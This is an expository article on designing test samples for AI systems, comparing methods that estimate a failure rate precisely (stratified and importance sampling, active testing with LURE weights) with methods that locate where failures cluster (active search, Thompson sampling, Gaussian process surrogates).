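# Designing test samples that measure an AI system's failure rate and also find where it fails

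## What do a failure rate and a map of failures each require from a test sample?

To evaluate an AI system, an evaluator runs it on test inputs and judges each result a success or a failure. The inputs are nearly always a sample. A chatbot, for example, can receive far more different requests than anyone could test, and each test takes computing time and often a person to mark the answer. The evaluator may want to know how often the system fails, or on which inputs the failures concentrate. A sample that answers one of these questions well can be nearly useless for the other.

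### Definitions

The *input distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in the use that the evaluation stands for. Software engineers call it the operational profile. Write Q(x) for the probability that an input from that use is x, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails on x. For a simple conventional program f(x) is either 0 or 1, because the same input always produces the same output. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so f(x) can lie anywhere in between. The *failure rate* p is the probability that the system fails on a random input from the input distribution:

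p = Σ Q(x) f(x), where the sum runs over all inputs x.

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues gave this definition for ordinary programs in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). Zhao argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) that the same concepts hold for language models, although the modelling is much harder.

A *failure region* is a set of similar inputs on which failures are much more frequent than elsewhere. (Frankl and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the set of failing inputs that one particular change to the program would fix. That suits code better than it suits neural networks.)

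Because p depends on Q as well as on f, the same system can have different failure rates for different users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's requests resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the failure rate is about 12.7%. If the proportions are reversed, it is about 41.2%.

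### What simple random sampling delivers

Nobody can compute p from the formula, since f is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate it. An *estimator* is a rule that turns test results into a guess. The plainest design is *simple random sampling*: take n inputs at random from the input distribution, without favouring any, and record yᵢ = 1 if test i fails and yᵢ = 0 if it succeeds. The estimator is the observed proportion of failures:

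p̂ = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n.

Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh samples. The *bias* of the estimator is the gap between its average over those repetitions and the truth, E[p̂] − p. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of p̂ from its own average, E[(p̂ − E[p̂])²], and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which puts the typical scatter back into the units of p. Under simple random sampling the bias is zero. A single test has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent tests divides that by n, so

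standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Suppose a customer-support assistant fails on 20% of billing disputes, which make up 5% of its requests, and on 1% of everything else. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 1.95%. An evaluator who tests it on 1,000 random requests can expect about 20 failures. The estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so a typical 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.1% to 2.8%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

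The formula depends only on p and n, so it gives the same result whether the failures are concentrated in one area or spread evenly. The evaluator does not need a theory about where the failures are, which is a great advantage when the goal is only to measure the rate.

By contrast, if an evaluator suspects billing disputes and devotes half the tests to them, the raw proportion of failures will settle around 10.5%, more than five times the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. An evaluator who knows the true share of each category can remove it by weighting the results, and some uneven samples then give a more precise rate than simple random sampling does.

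If n tests are drawn without repeats from a fixed file of N inputs, the variance is multiplied by a further factor of (N − n)/(N − 1), as *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) notes for neural network testing. For 1,000 tests out of 10,000 inputs, this reduces the standard error by about 5%.

The zero bias and the formula depend on assumptions that often fail for language models: the file of inputs matches actual use, the judge of each answer is accurate, the system stays the same throughout, and the tests are independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 results can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials, for instance when many of them are turns in the same conversations. Treating such results as independent makes the interval too narrow.

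### When few tests fail, or none

If a system fails at rate p, a simple random sample of n tests contains np failures on average, which is a small number for a good system. This number determines how precisely the sample estimates p. When p is small, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(np). Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% of its value therefore takes around 100 failures, and estimating it to within 1% takes around 10,000, regardless of how many tests succeed.

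*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works out an extreme case in which the true failure rate, p, is 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator wants a standard error of 1 in a million. Since 1 − p is almost exactly 1, the formula rearranges to n ≈ p / (standard error)², which is 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹², or 10 million tests. These would produce about 100 failures.

Most evaluators run far fewer tests than that. Someone who gives the same system 10,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The estimate p̂ is then zero, and so is the standard error computed from it, which would imply certainty that the system never fails. The usual remedy is the *rule of three*, under which the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after n independent tests without a failure runs from 0 to about 3/n. If the rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting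 this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. So 10,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate in this example. To support a claim that it is below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

### A rate, a collection of failures and a map

An evaluation can produce a failure rate, a collection of inputs on which the system failed, or a map of failure probability over the inputs. The rate is one number with its uncertainty. The map estimates f(x), the probability of failure on input x, or more often the average of f within each group of inputs, such as billing disputes, password resets or refunds.

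An evaluator who has an accurate map of failures and knows the input distribution can compute the overall failure rate by averaging the rates for each kind of input, weighted by how common it is. The overall rate isn't enough to recover the map, because a 2% rate could mean a 2% risk on every request, or a 20% risk on a tenth of requests and none on the rest. A list of failures isn't enough to produce either the rate or the map. Forty failures on billing disputes are alarming if the evaluator tried fifty disputes but reassuring if they tried fifty thousand, so a map needs the successes too.

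Different people need the failure rate and the map of failures. A release decision calls for a rate, preferably with an upper bound. Zhao gives an invented rule for accepting a support service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. A service with an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9% would not pass. That decision does not depend on where the failures occur.

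To repair a system, developers want failing inputs that they can diagnose and retrain on. It hardly matters if these inputs are unrepresentative, as long as they include the failures worth fixing. Guerriero and colleagues complain that a representative sample serves these developers badly. It contains failures in about the same proportion as ordinary use does, so for an accurate network, most of the labelling effort goes into examples the network already gets right.

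People who set limits on a system's use need a map of its failures, for example to decide which requests an assistant should pass to a human or in what weather a drone may fly. Robotics engineers often start from a safe operating envelope, a set of conditions within which the system should stay out of danger. They usually compute it from a simplified model, and DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns that a region that looks safe in theory can contain hidden pockets of failure. A low overall failure rate is weak evidence against such pockets, because a pocket that the system seldom reaches in operation adds little to the rate.

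In the support example, 1,000 random requests include only about 50 billing disputes. Ten of those would fail on average, and the standard error on the 20% figure is 5.7 percentage points, so the evaluator could place the risk between 9% and 31%, which is enough to notice a problem. For a type of request that makes up one in a thousand, the same sample contains one test on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A map needs tests in every part of the input space it covers, including parts too rare to affect the rate much. It also needs a way to describe inputs that shows whether two of them are similar.

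The literature on autonomous vehicles and aircraft divides the work a little differently. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, lists finding disturbances that make the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, but not mapping failures. The second task is a hybrid because it requires a model of how often disturbances occur but returns only an example, which Stanford AI Lab defines as the failing sequence of disturbances with the highest probability.

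### How unevenly failures fall

A map of failures is worth making only if failures cluster in certain inputs, and in the cases that researchers have examined closely, they often do. Kim and colleagues took school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. They ran small language models on all the versions, taking a majority vote over repeated answers. For one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on its low reasoning setting, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In a problem about fruit, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. These are the most striking cases, and they come from small models doing simple arithmetic. But because the researchers ran every version, the clustering cannot be an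 accident of which versions they chose to test.

Evidence from stronger models is harder to interpret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that errors about positions, directions or paths in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%.

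This is a strong hint for a developer deciding what to repair, but it is not a failure rate for any real use. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from seed questions, each of which at least one of five models had got wrong within four attempts. The 73% is the share of failures that involved images, not the probability of failing on an image, so it would rise if the exam contained more images. A map requires dividing the failures in each category by the attempts in that category, and even then it would describe only questions that passed Kelly and colleagues' filter.

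### Operational testing and debug testing

Software engineers made a similar distinction long before language models. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs from the operational profile and estimates reliability from the failures that occur. In *debug testing*, the tester looks for faults by choosing inputs that seem likely to expose them. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, applied the distinction to neural networks. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars and separate the two kinds of testing by whether the test cases come from the operational profile.

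Frankl and colleagues write that under any other choice of tests, the chance of hitting a failure region "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use". A tester who knows the sampling probabilities can correct for this, but Zhao adds that no weighting can replace observations from regions the tester left out.

Frankl and colleagues show that whether debug testing improves a system more than operational testing depends on the tester's instincts about where the system fails. Take a program with a single failure region, which ordinary use hits with probability q per input and debug tests hit with probability d. The probability that all T tests miss the region is (1 − q)ᵀ in operational testing and (1 − d)ᵀ in debug testing, so debug testing is more likely to find the region exactly when d is larger than q. A tester whose hunches put d below q would do better to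 imitate ordinary use. With q at 1 in 1,000 and d at 1 in 100, a thousand operational tests miss the region 37% of the time, while a thousand debug tests almost never do.

When a program has several failure regions, a tester who finds more failures than another can still end up with the less reliable program. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Operational testing tends to find the five-year fault first because it samples inputs as they occur in use.

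For extremely reliable systems this advantage disappears, because operational tests hardly ever fail and so give developers nothing to repair. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing is then the only option with some hope of improving the system. Even if debug testing does improve it, showing this would take an infeasible number of operational tests.

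## Which sample gives the most precise failure rate?

Simple random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate p. If the evaluator wants only p, a more complicated design is worth using only if it has lower variance for the same number of tests. Most such designs sample some inputs more heavily than others and weight the results to correct for this. To choose a good one, the evaluator has to guess which inputs are likely to fail, and a bad enough guess makes the estimate less precise than one from simple random sampling.

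### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the inputs into groups, called strata, before drawing any tests. Stratum h makes up a known share Wₕ of the input distribution and has an unknown failure rate pₕ. The evaluator runs nₕ random tests in each stratum, takes the observed failure rate p̂ₕ, and averages these rates by share:

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ.

This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator splits the tests, as long as every stratum gets at least one. Its variance does depend on the split:

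variance = Σ Wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ, where σₕ = √( pₕ(1 − pₕ) ).

Here σₕ is the standard deviation of a single result in stratum h. It is largest when half the inputs fail and zero when all pass or all fail.

The cautious choice is *proportional allocation*, which gives each stratum tests in proportion to its share. The variance is then Σ Wₕσₕ² / n. To compare this with the p(1 − p)/n of simple random sampling, split p(1 − p) into two parts:

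p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕσₕ² + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)².

The second sum measures how much the strata's failure rates differ. It adds to the error of a simple random sample because chance decides how many tests come from each stratum. Proportional allocation sets those numbers in advance, which removes the second sum. If the strata have identical failure rates, the two methods are equally precise.

*Neyman allocation* makes nₕ proportional to Wₕσₕ. One extra test in stratum h lowers the variance by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator could improve the estimate by moving a test there from the other. At the best allocation, the reduction is therefore the same in every stratum, and so is Wₕσₕ/nₕ. The variance is then (Σ Wₕσₕ)² / n.

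The customer-support assistant from earlier fails on 20% of billing disputes, which make up 5% of requests, and on 1% of all other requests. With 1,000 tests, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Tests on billing disputes | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 50 | 0.44 |
| Proportional allocation | 50 | 0.42 |
| Neyman allocation | 175 | 0.36 |
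| Half the tests on billing disputes | 500 | 0.43 |
| Four fifths of the tests on billing disputes | 800 | 0.67 |

The best split lowers the variance by 31%, so about 690 tests give the precision that would otherwise take 1,000. The saving is modest even though billing disputes fail twenty times as often as other requests, because σₕ grows only with the square root of a small failure rate and so is just four times as large for billing disputes. The other requests also produce almost half of all failures, which the evaluator still has to measure.

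In practice nobody knows σₕ in advance. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of guessing it in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, on many image-classification tasks. They used either CLIP's own confidence or that of a larger version to predict how likely CLIP was to label each image correctly, then sorted the images into ten strata by this prediction. Proportional allocation was at least as precise as simple random sampling throughout. Its benefit ranged from none on some tasks to a roughly tenfold reduction in the labels needed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

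Neyman allocation was less reliable and sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On PASCAL VOC 2007, another photo collection, CLIP's predicted accuracy in one stratum was close to 100%. The formula therefore made σₕ almost zero there and assigned the stratum very few tests, although CLIP's results in it varied a good deal. The problem disappeared when the researchers used the larger model's predictions and calibrated them, adjusting them so that, for example, CLIP is right on about 90% of the images with a predicted accuracy of 90%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default, with Neyman allocation as an option for evaluators with well-calibrated predictions.

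### Importance sampling and the square root

Stratified sampling treats all inputs in a stratum alike, whereas importance sampling can give each input its own probability. The evaluator draws tests from a *proposal distribution* g(x) instead of the input distribution Q(x), and multiplies each result by the weight Q(x)/g(x):

p̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ Q(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ).

An input sampled three times as often as it occurs in real use therefore counts a third as much. The average weighted result is Σ g(x) × [Q(x)/g(x)] × f(x), which simplifies to Σ Q(x) f(x), or p. The estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives a positive probability to every input that might fail in use.

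The best proposal is the one with the lowest variance. Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the variance works out as

variance = (1/n) [ Σ Q(x)² f(x)/g(x) − p² ].

Only the sum depends on g. As with Neyman allocation, at the minimum the evaluator cannot gain by moving a little probability from one input to another. This requires Q(x)² f(x)/g(x)² to be the same for every input that can fail, so the best proposal is

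g*(x) ∝ Q(x) √f(x).

If every input either always passes or always fails, f(x) is 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal is then Q(x) f(x)/p, the input distribution restricted to the failures. Every test drawn from it fails, and every failure has a weight of exactly p, so a single test gives the failure rate exactly. Nobody could run this design without already knowing all the failures and the value of p, but the cross-entropy method for very rare failures aims for this design and approaches it in rounds, by refitting the proposal to the failures found so far.

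When failures are partly random, sampling in proportion to the square root of the failure probability, rather than the probability itself, gives a more precise estimate. If every input has some chance of failing, using the probability itself, with g(x) = Q(x) f(x)/p, makes the sum in the variance formula equal p. The variance is then p(1 − p)/n, the same as for simple random sampling. This proposal tests low-risk inputs so rarely that their occasional failures get very large weights, which cancels the gain on the risky ones. In the support example, it would allocate 51% of the tests to billing disputes and give a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The square-root proposal allocates 19% to them and reduces the standard error to 0.37 points.

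The same formula applies when a system's answer is fixed but the evaluator doesn't yet know whether it is right. For example, an evaluator might give an unmarked exam answer a 10% chance of being wrong. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains why the square root is still correct. The variance contains the square of each item's loss (the numerical penalty for a wrong answer), so the evaluator should average the squared loss over the possible outcomes and then take the root. For pass/fail results the loss is 0 or 1, so the average squared loss is f(x) and its root is √f(x).

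Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, studied a variant that divides the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This adds a small bias, which shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows. The best proposal for this variant is

g*(x) ∝ Q(x) √( (1 − 2p) f(x) + p² ).

For a small failure rate, this is close to the square-root rule, except that inputs that never fail still have a small probability of being sampled. At a failure rate of one half, it equals the input distribution, so unequal sampling doesn't improve precision. Sawade replaces the unknown f(x) with the tested classifier's own confidence. A poor substitute increases the number of tests needed for a given precision, but the estimate still converges on the true rate as long as the weights stay below a fixed limit.

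### Active testing and the LURE weights

In many evaluations, the inputs are a fixed pool of N items whose correct answers nobody has written down yet. Running the system on all of them may be cheap, while paying an expert to label even a few hundred is not. *Active testing* is a way of choosing which n items to label in order to estimate the system's average loss over the whole pool. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, set out the procedure:

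1. The evaluator builds a surrogate, here a second model that predicts the correct answer to each item, and compares its predictions with the tested system's answers. Items where the two disagree, or where the surrogate is unsure, get a high expected loss.
2. The evaluator turns the expected losses into probabilities over the items not yet drawn, with a minimum probability for every item.
3. The evaluator draws one item at random with these probabilities, obtains its label, and records both the result and the probability qₘ that the item had of coming up at this draw.
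4. If retraining is affordable, the evaluator updates the surrogate with the new label. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are n labels.
5. The evaluator takes a weighted average of the n results.

Ordinary importance weights would give a biased answer in the last step, because each item leaves the pool once the evaluator has drawn it. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights that correct for this and called the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. For pass/fail results it is

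p̂ = (1/n) Σ vₘ yₘ, with

vₘ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 ],

where m runs from the first draw to the n-th.

The formula combines n estimates of the pool's failure rate, one from each draw. By draw m, the evaluator knows the results of m − 1 items. Dividing the new result by the probability of drawing that item, yₘ/qₘ, gives an unbiased estimate of the number of failures among the remaining items. Adding the failures already found and dividing by N gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's failure rate. A plain average of the n estimates would count early results too heavily, because an early result enters every later estimate. Farquhar and colleagues instead combine the estimates in fixed proportions so that the average weight is 1 at every position in the draw order.

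At draw m, N − m + 1 items are left. If they all have the same probability of being drawn, the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1, as in simple random sampling. If the probabilities differ and the evaluator labels 100 items from a pool of 10,000, the first item drawn has a weight of 0.21 if its probability was five times the uniform probability, and 4.96 if it was a fifth of the uniform probability.

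The probabilities may depend on every earlier result, but no remaining item may have a probability of zero. If the design can never reach certain items, the estimated rate is too low by those items' share of the failures. An evaluator who always labels the most suspicious item next gives every other item a probability of zero, so the weights are invalid. To fix this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an item uniformly at random with some small probability at each draw and following the preferred rule otherwise. They also prove that drawing items in proportion to their true losses makes the estimate exact for any number of labels, which is the pool version of the result about sampling only failures.

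Kossen and colleagues tried active testing on image classifiers. For the same precision as simple random sampling, it needed about a quarter of the labels on the easier datasets and about half on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The choice of surrogate made a large difference. In one experiment with a neural network trained on only 250 clothing images, choosing items by the network's own uncertainty gave a worse estimate than simple random sampling. A random forest, which takes much less compute, gave the best estimates. It helped mainly because it made different mistakes from the network, so it could identify errors that the network was confident about.

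Kossen and colleagues draw items in proportion to the expected loss, without taking the square root, which looks suboptimal for estimating failure rates. With pass/fail results and a well-calibrated surrogate, this method is no more precise than simple random sampling. They still needed fewer labels to estimate accuracy on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the minimum probability shifted some tests back to items that looked safe.

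### Results for language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Retraining a large surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation, so they gave theirs a few labelled examples in its prompt and did not update it afterwards. They evaluated two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, with up to 400 labels. The error of the estimate was typically 25% to 50% lower than with simple random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a target model ten times its size.

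The one clear failure was on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced it to wrong labels in the dataset. When both models confidently give the same correct answer, the item has almost no chance of selection. If it is selected anyway and its label is wrong, the evaluator records a huge loss and multiplies it by a huge weight, which could explain the failure.

These tasks have a fixed list of possible answers, but language models mostly write free text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to free text by measuring the surrogate's uncertainty about each successive word fragment and averaging over the answer. With 100 labels, this failed to beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. One reason is that a model can be unsure how to phrase an answer while being sure what the answer is.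 They therefore switched to *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the surrogate answers the same question repeatedly. LURE still did no better than simple random sampling. They attribute this to the weights on individual items, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that the target model gets wrong.

Their own method uses semantic entropy to form strata instead. The surrogate answers every question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size, ordered by semantic entropy. In each stratum Liu and colleagues compute sₕ, the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and they set the number of labels by

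nₕ ∝ Nₕ × ( √( sₕ(1 − sₕ) ) + 0.75 ),

where Nₕ is the number of questions in the stratum. The square root stands in for the unknown σₕ of Neyman allocation. Since it can never exceed 0.5, the added 0.75 dominates the formula, and no question can have more than 1.67 times another's chance of selection. So this is a rather timid version of Neyman allocation, much closer to proportional allocation than the name suggests.

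Liu and colleagues tested it on exam-style questions with checkable answers, using Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of labels each design needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Surrogate and target | Simple random sampling | Liu and colleagues | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic subjects (3,000) | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
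| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning (12,032) | Qwen-3.5 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science (198) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench, questions about images (4,329) | Qwen-3-VL 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than under simple random sampling, which means a standard error about 15% smaller. This gain is real but fairly small, and a better allocation rule would add little to it. On MMLU-Redux, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of that of simple random sampling. Neyman allocation with the true σₕ, which requires labelling the whole pool, reached 82.8%, and proportional allocation on the same strata reached 91.4%. Differences of a few points here are probably noise, since at 100 labels the method had a lower error than Neyman allocation with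 the true σₕ, which is in theory optimal. To do much better, an evaluator would need a better predictor of the target's mistakes, so that the strata separate right from wrong answers more sharply.

In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) kept LURE but changed the task given to the model. They turned each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement built from the option the model considered second most likely, which puts the model's uncertainty on the same scale for every question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an older and fairly small model, on two medical question sets (PubMedQA and MedQA) and one of school science (AI2_ARC), labelling between 5% and 50% of each pool. Their best selection rule lowered the average squared error across budgets and datasets by about 40% compared with simple random sampling.

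Other rules in the same experiment did badly. Choosing questions by the model's raw uncertainty gave 4.5 times the error of simple random sampling on PubMedQA and almost twice the error across the three datasets. A rule based on how far the model's probabilities diverged from a second model's was nearly fifty times worse than simple random sampling overall.

The winning rule scores each statement by −½ log P(true) − ½ log P(false), using the model's probabilities. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe it as giving less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident. The formula they print does the opposite, because the score rises from 0.69 when the model is undecided to 2.31 when it is 99% sure. If they drew questions in proportion to this score, a question the model answered confidently was more likely to be tested than one it was unsure about. That may well explain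 the rule's success, since a confident mistake distorts a LURE estimate most when the design gave that question almost no chance of being drawn. The scores also vary much less than raw uncertainty, which is about twelve times as high for an undecided model as for one that is 99% sure. So both designs that worked in these studies avoided giving too few tests to the questions that looked safe.

### When unequal sampling does worse than random sampling

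A poor guide can greatly increase the variance of an importance sampling estimate. Each input contributes Q(x)² f(x)/g(x) to the variance, so an input that fails often but has a tiny probability under the proposal can outweigh all the others. Sampling risky inputs too rarely can therefore ruin the estimate, which is worse than wasting some tests on safe inputs.

Suppose a surrogate wrongly rates billing disputes as the safest requests, and the evaluator spends only 10 of 1,000 tests on them. The standard error rises from 0.44 percentage points under simple random sampling to 0.70, and the evaluator would need about two and a half times as many tests to make up the difference. The estimate is still unbiased, but a single evaluation can be far off. In about one such evaluation in ten, none of the ten billing disputes fails. The estimate is then about 0.95%, half the true rate, and the standard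 error computed from the results is only about 0.3 points, so the evaluator can't tell from the results that the estimate is too low.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues saw the same method do very well and rather badly. With 500 labels, LURE's median squared error on one table of numerical data was about a thirtieth of that of simple random sampling. On CIFAR-10 it was about twice as large. They attribute LURE's poor results on images to a surrogate that tracked the losses badly and so produced erratic weights. The uncertainty estimates suffered too, as LURE's nominal 90% confidence intervals on CIFAR-10 contained the true value in only 68% of runs. (The losses here were graded instead of pass/fail, but the weights work the same way.)

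A guide can also go out of date, because many methods use earlier models' results to choose test items. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on efficient language-model evaluation, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that the advantage of these methods may shrink when a new model is much better than the old ones, and that random sampling can then remain competitive.

An evaluator can limit how much a bad guide increases the variance by drawing a fixed fraction ε of the tests from the input distribution and the rest from the preferred proposal. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so the sum in the variance formula cannot exceed p/ε. If ε is one half and the failure rate is small, the variance is at most about double that of simple random sampling, however bad the guide is.

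The evaluator can also keep the sample random and use the guide afterwards. They run a failure predictor that takes little compute over the whole pool, take its average prediction, and add the average difference between actual and predicted results in a random labelled sample. If the predictor is good, these differences vary less than the raw results, so the estimate is more precise. Fogliato and colleagues found that with calibrated predictions this did about as well as proportional allocation and never worse than the plain average, but uncalibrated predictions sometimes made the estimate much worse. In the experiments of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, a random sample with this correction beat both the uncorrected random sample and LURE on all four datasets where they compared them. The most precise design combined the correction with unequal sampling, choosing items by how wrong the predictor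 was likely to be about them.

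## Which sample best shows where the failures are?

An evaluator who only wants to find failures can choose each test to help the search most, and does not need a random sample, known sampling probabilities or weights. The best next test often depends on whether the goal is to reach a first failure quickly, collect as many failures as possible, find different kinds of failure, or locate the boundary of a failure region.

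### The next test depends on the goal

A small example, adapted from *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012), shows how the goals can require different tests. An evaluator of a support assistant has three requests left to try but can run only two tests. Two of the requests concern a duplicate charge and have almost identical wording, so either both will fail or both will pass, with a 30% chance that both fail. The third asks for a password reset and has a 40% chance of failing, independent of the others.

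The evaluator should start with the password reset if they want to find a first failure as soon as possible, because it is the most likely to fail. If they want to find as many failures as possible, they should start with a duplicate charge. If it fails, they can test its twin, which will fail too, and if it passes, they can still test the password reset. The expected number of failures is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88, compared with 0.70 for starting with the password reset.

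An evaluator who wants to find different kinds of failure should test one duplicate charge and the password reset, because once one duplicate charge has failed, the other can't reveal a new kind. Those two tests also show which of the three requests fail. With only one test, a duplicate charge would reveal more than the password reset, since its result also applies to the other duplicate charge.

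### Collecting many failures

Garnett and colleagues call the search for as many targets as possible *active search*. With one test left, the best choice is the input most likely to fail. With more tests left, evaluators should also consider what they would learn from each result about other inputs, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of tests planned ahead. Garnett and colleagues prove that planning further ahead can improve the result by an arbitrarily large factor, but the gain in their experiment was modest. They searched 38,079 research papers for the 2,198 that came from one machine-learning conference. After 500 tests, planning one step ahead had found 167 of them on average, and planning three steps ahead had found 187. Random choice would have found about 29.

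In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) searched for failures of a GPT-4o agent in 70 airline-booking scenarios, using 824 recorded trials. They weighted each failure by its impact, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. Their method, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate. Before each trial, it draws one random value from every distribution, multiplies each value by that scenario's impact, and runs the scenario with the highest product. Scenarios with few trials have wide distributions, so the method sometimes draws a high value for them and runs them again.

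With 50 trials, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed search could have found, while cycling evenly through the scenarios found 25%. A simpler rule, which usually ran the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, found 82%. The advantage over cycling shrank with more trials, and at 700 trials cycling found 81%.

These totals include repeats. Each scenario had between 6 and 17 recorded trials, so a search could in principle get the maximum score for 50 trials by rerunning a few severe scenarios that always fail. A developer would then learn about only those few problems.

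### Finding different kinds of failure

*Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) discourages such repetition by making each further find of the same kind worth less than the one before. In the main experiments, m finds of the same kind are worth log(m + 1), summed over all kinds. The first failure of a new kind adds 0.69, while the eleventh adds only 0.09. Suppose an evaluator has already found ten billing failures and has one test left. Another billing dispute with an 80% chance of failing has an expected value of 0.07. A request with a 15% chance of revealing a new kind of failure has an expected value of 0.10, so it is the better test.

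Nguyen and Garnett prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value, so practical methods have to approximate. Their formula also needs a list of the possible kinds and an estimate of each kind's probability for every input. Someone testing a new AI system rarely has such a list.

### Gaussian process surrogates

All these rules need a surrogate that estimates how likely each untested input is to fail. A common choice is a *Gaussian process*, which gives two numbers for every input: a prediction, and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. Both depend on how similar the input is to those already tested. The evaluator therefore has to choose a formula for similarity, called the *kernel*. A popular one is

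k(x, x′) = exp( −d² / 2h² ),

where d is the distance between inputs x and x′, and the width h sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For text, d is usually the distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Suppose the prediction for every input starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and one test then gives the value y. For an input whose similarity to the tested one is k, the prediction becomes k × y and the standard deviation becomes √(1 − k²). At a distance of h, the similarity is 0.61, so the prediction moves 61% of the way to y and the standard deviation falls to 0.80. At a distance of 3h, the similarity is 0.01 and the test changes almost nothing. After many tests the formulas are

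μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y and σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k,

where y lists the results, k lists the similarities between x and each tested input, and K is the table of similarities among the tested inputs. The inverse of K stops ten nearly identical tests from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. For noisy results, the evaluator adds the variance of the noise to the diagonal of K.

These predictions can be any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For pass/fail results, the evaluator can treat the prediction as a score g and convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes 88%.

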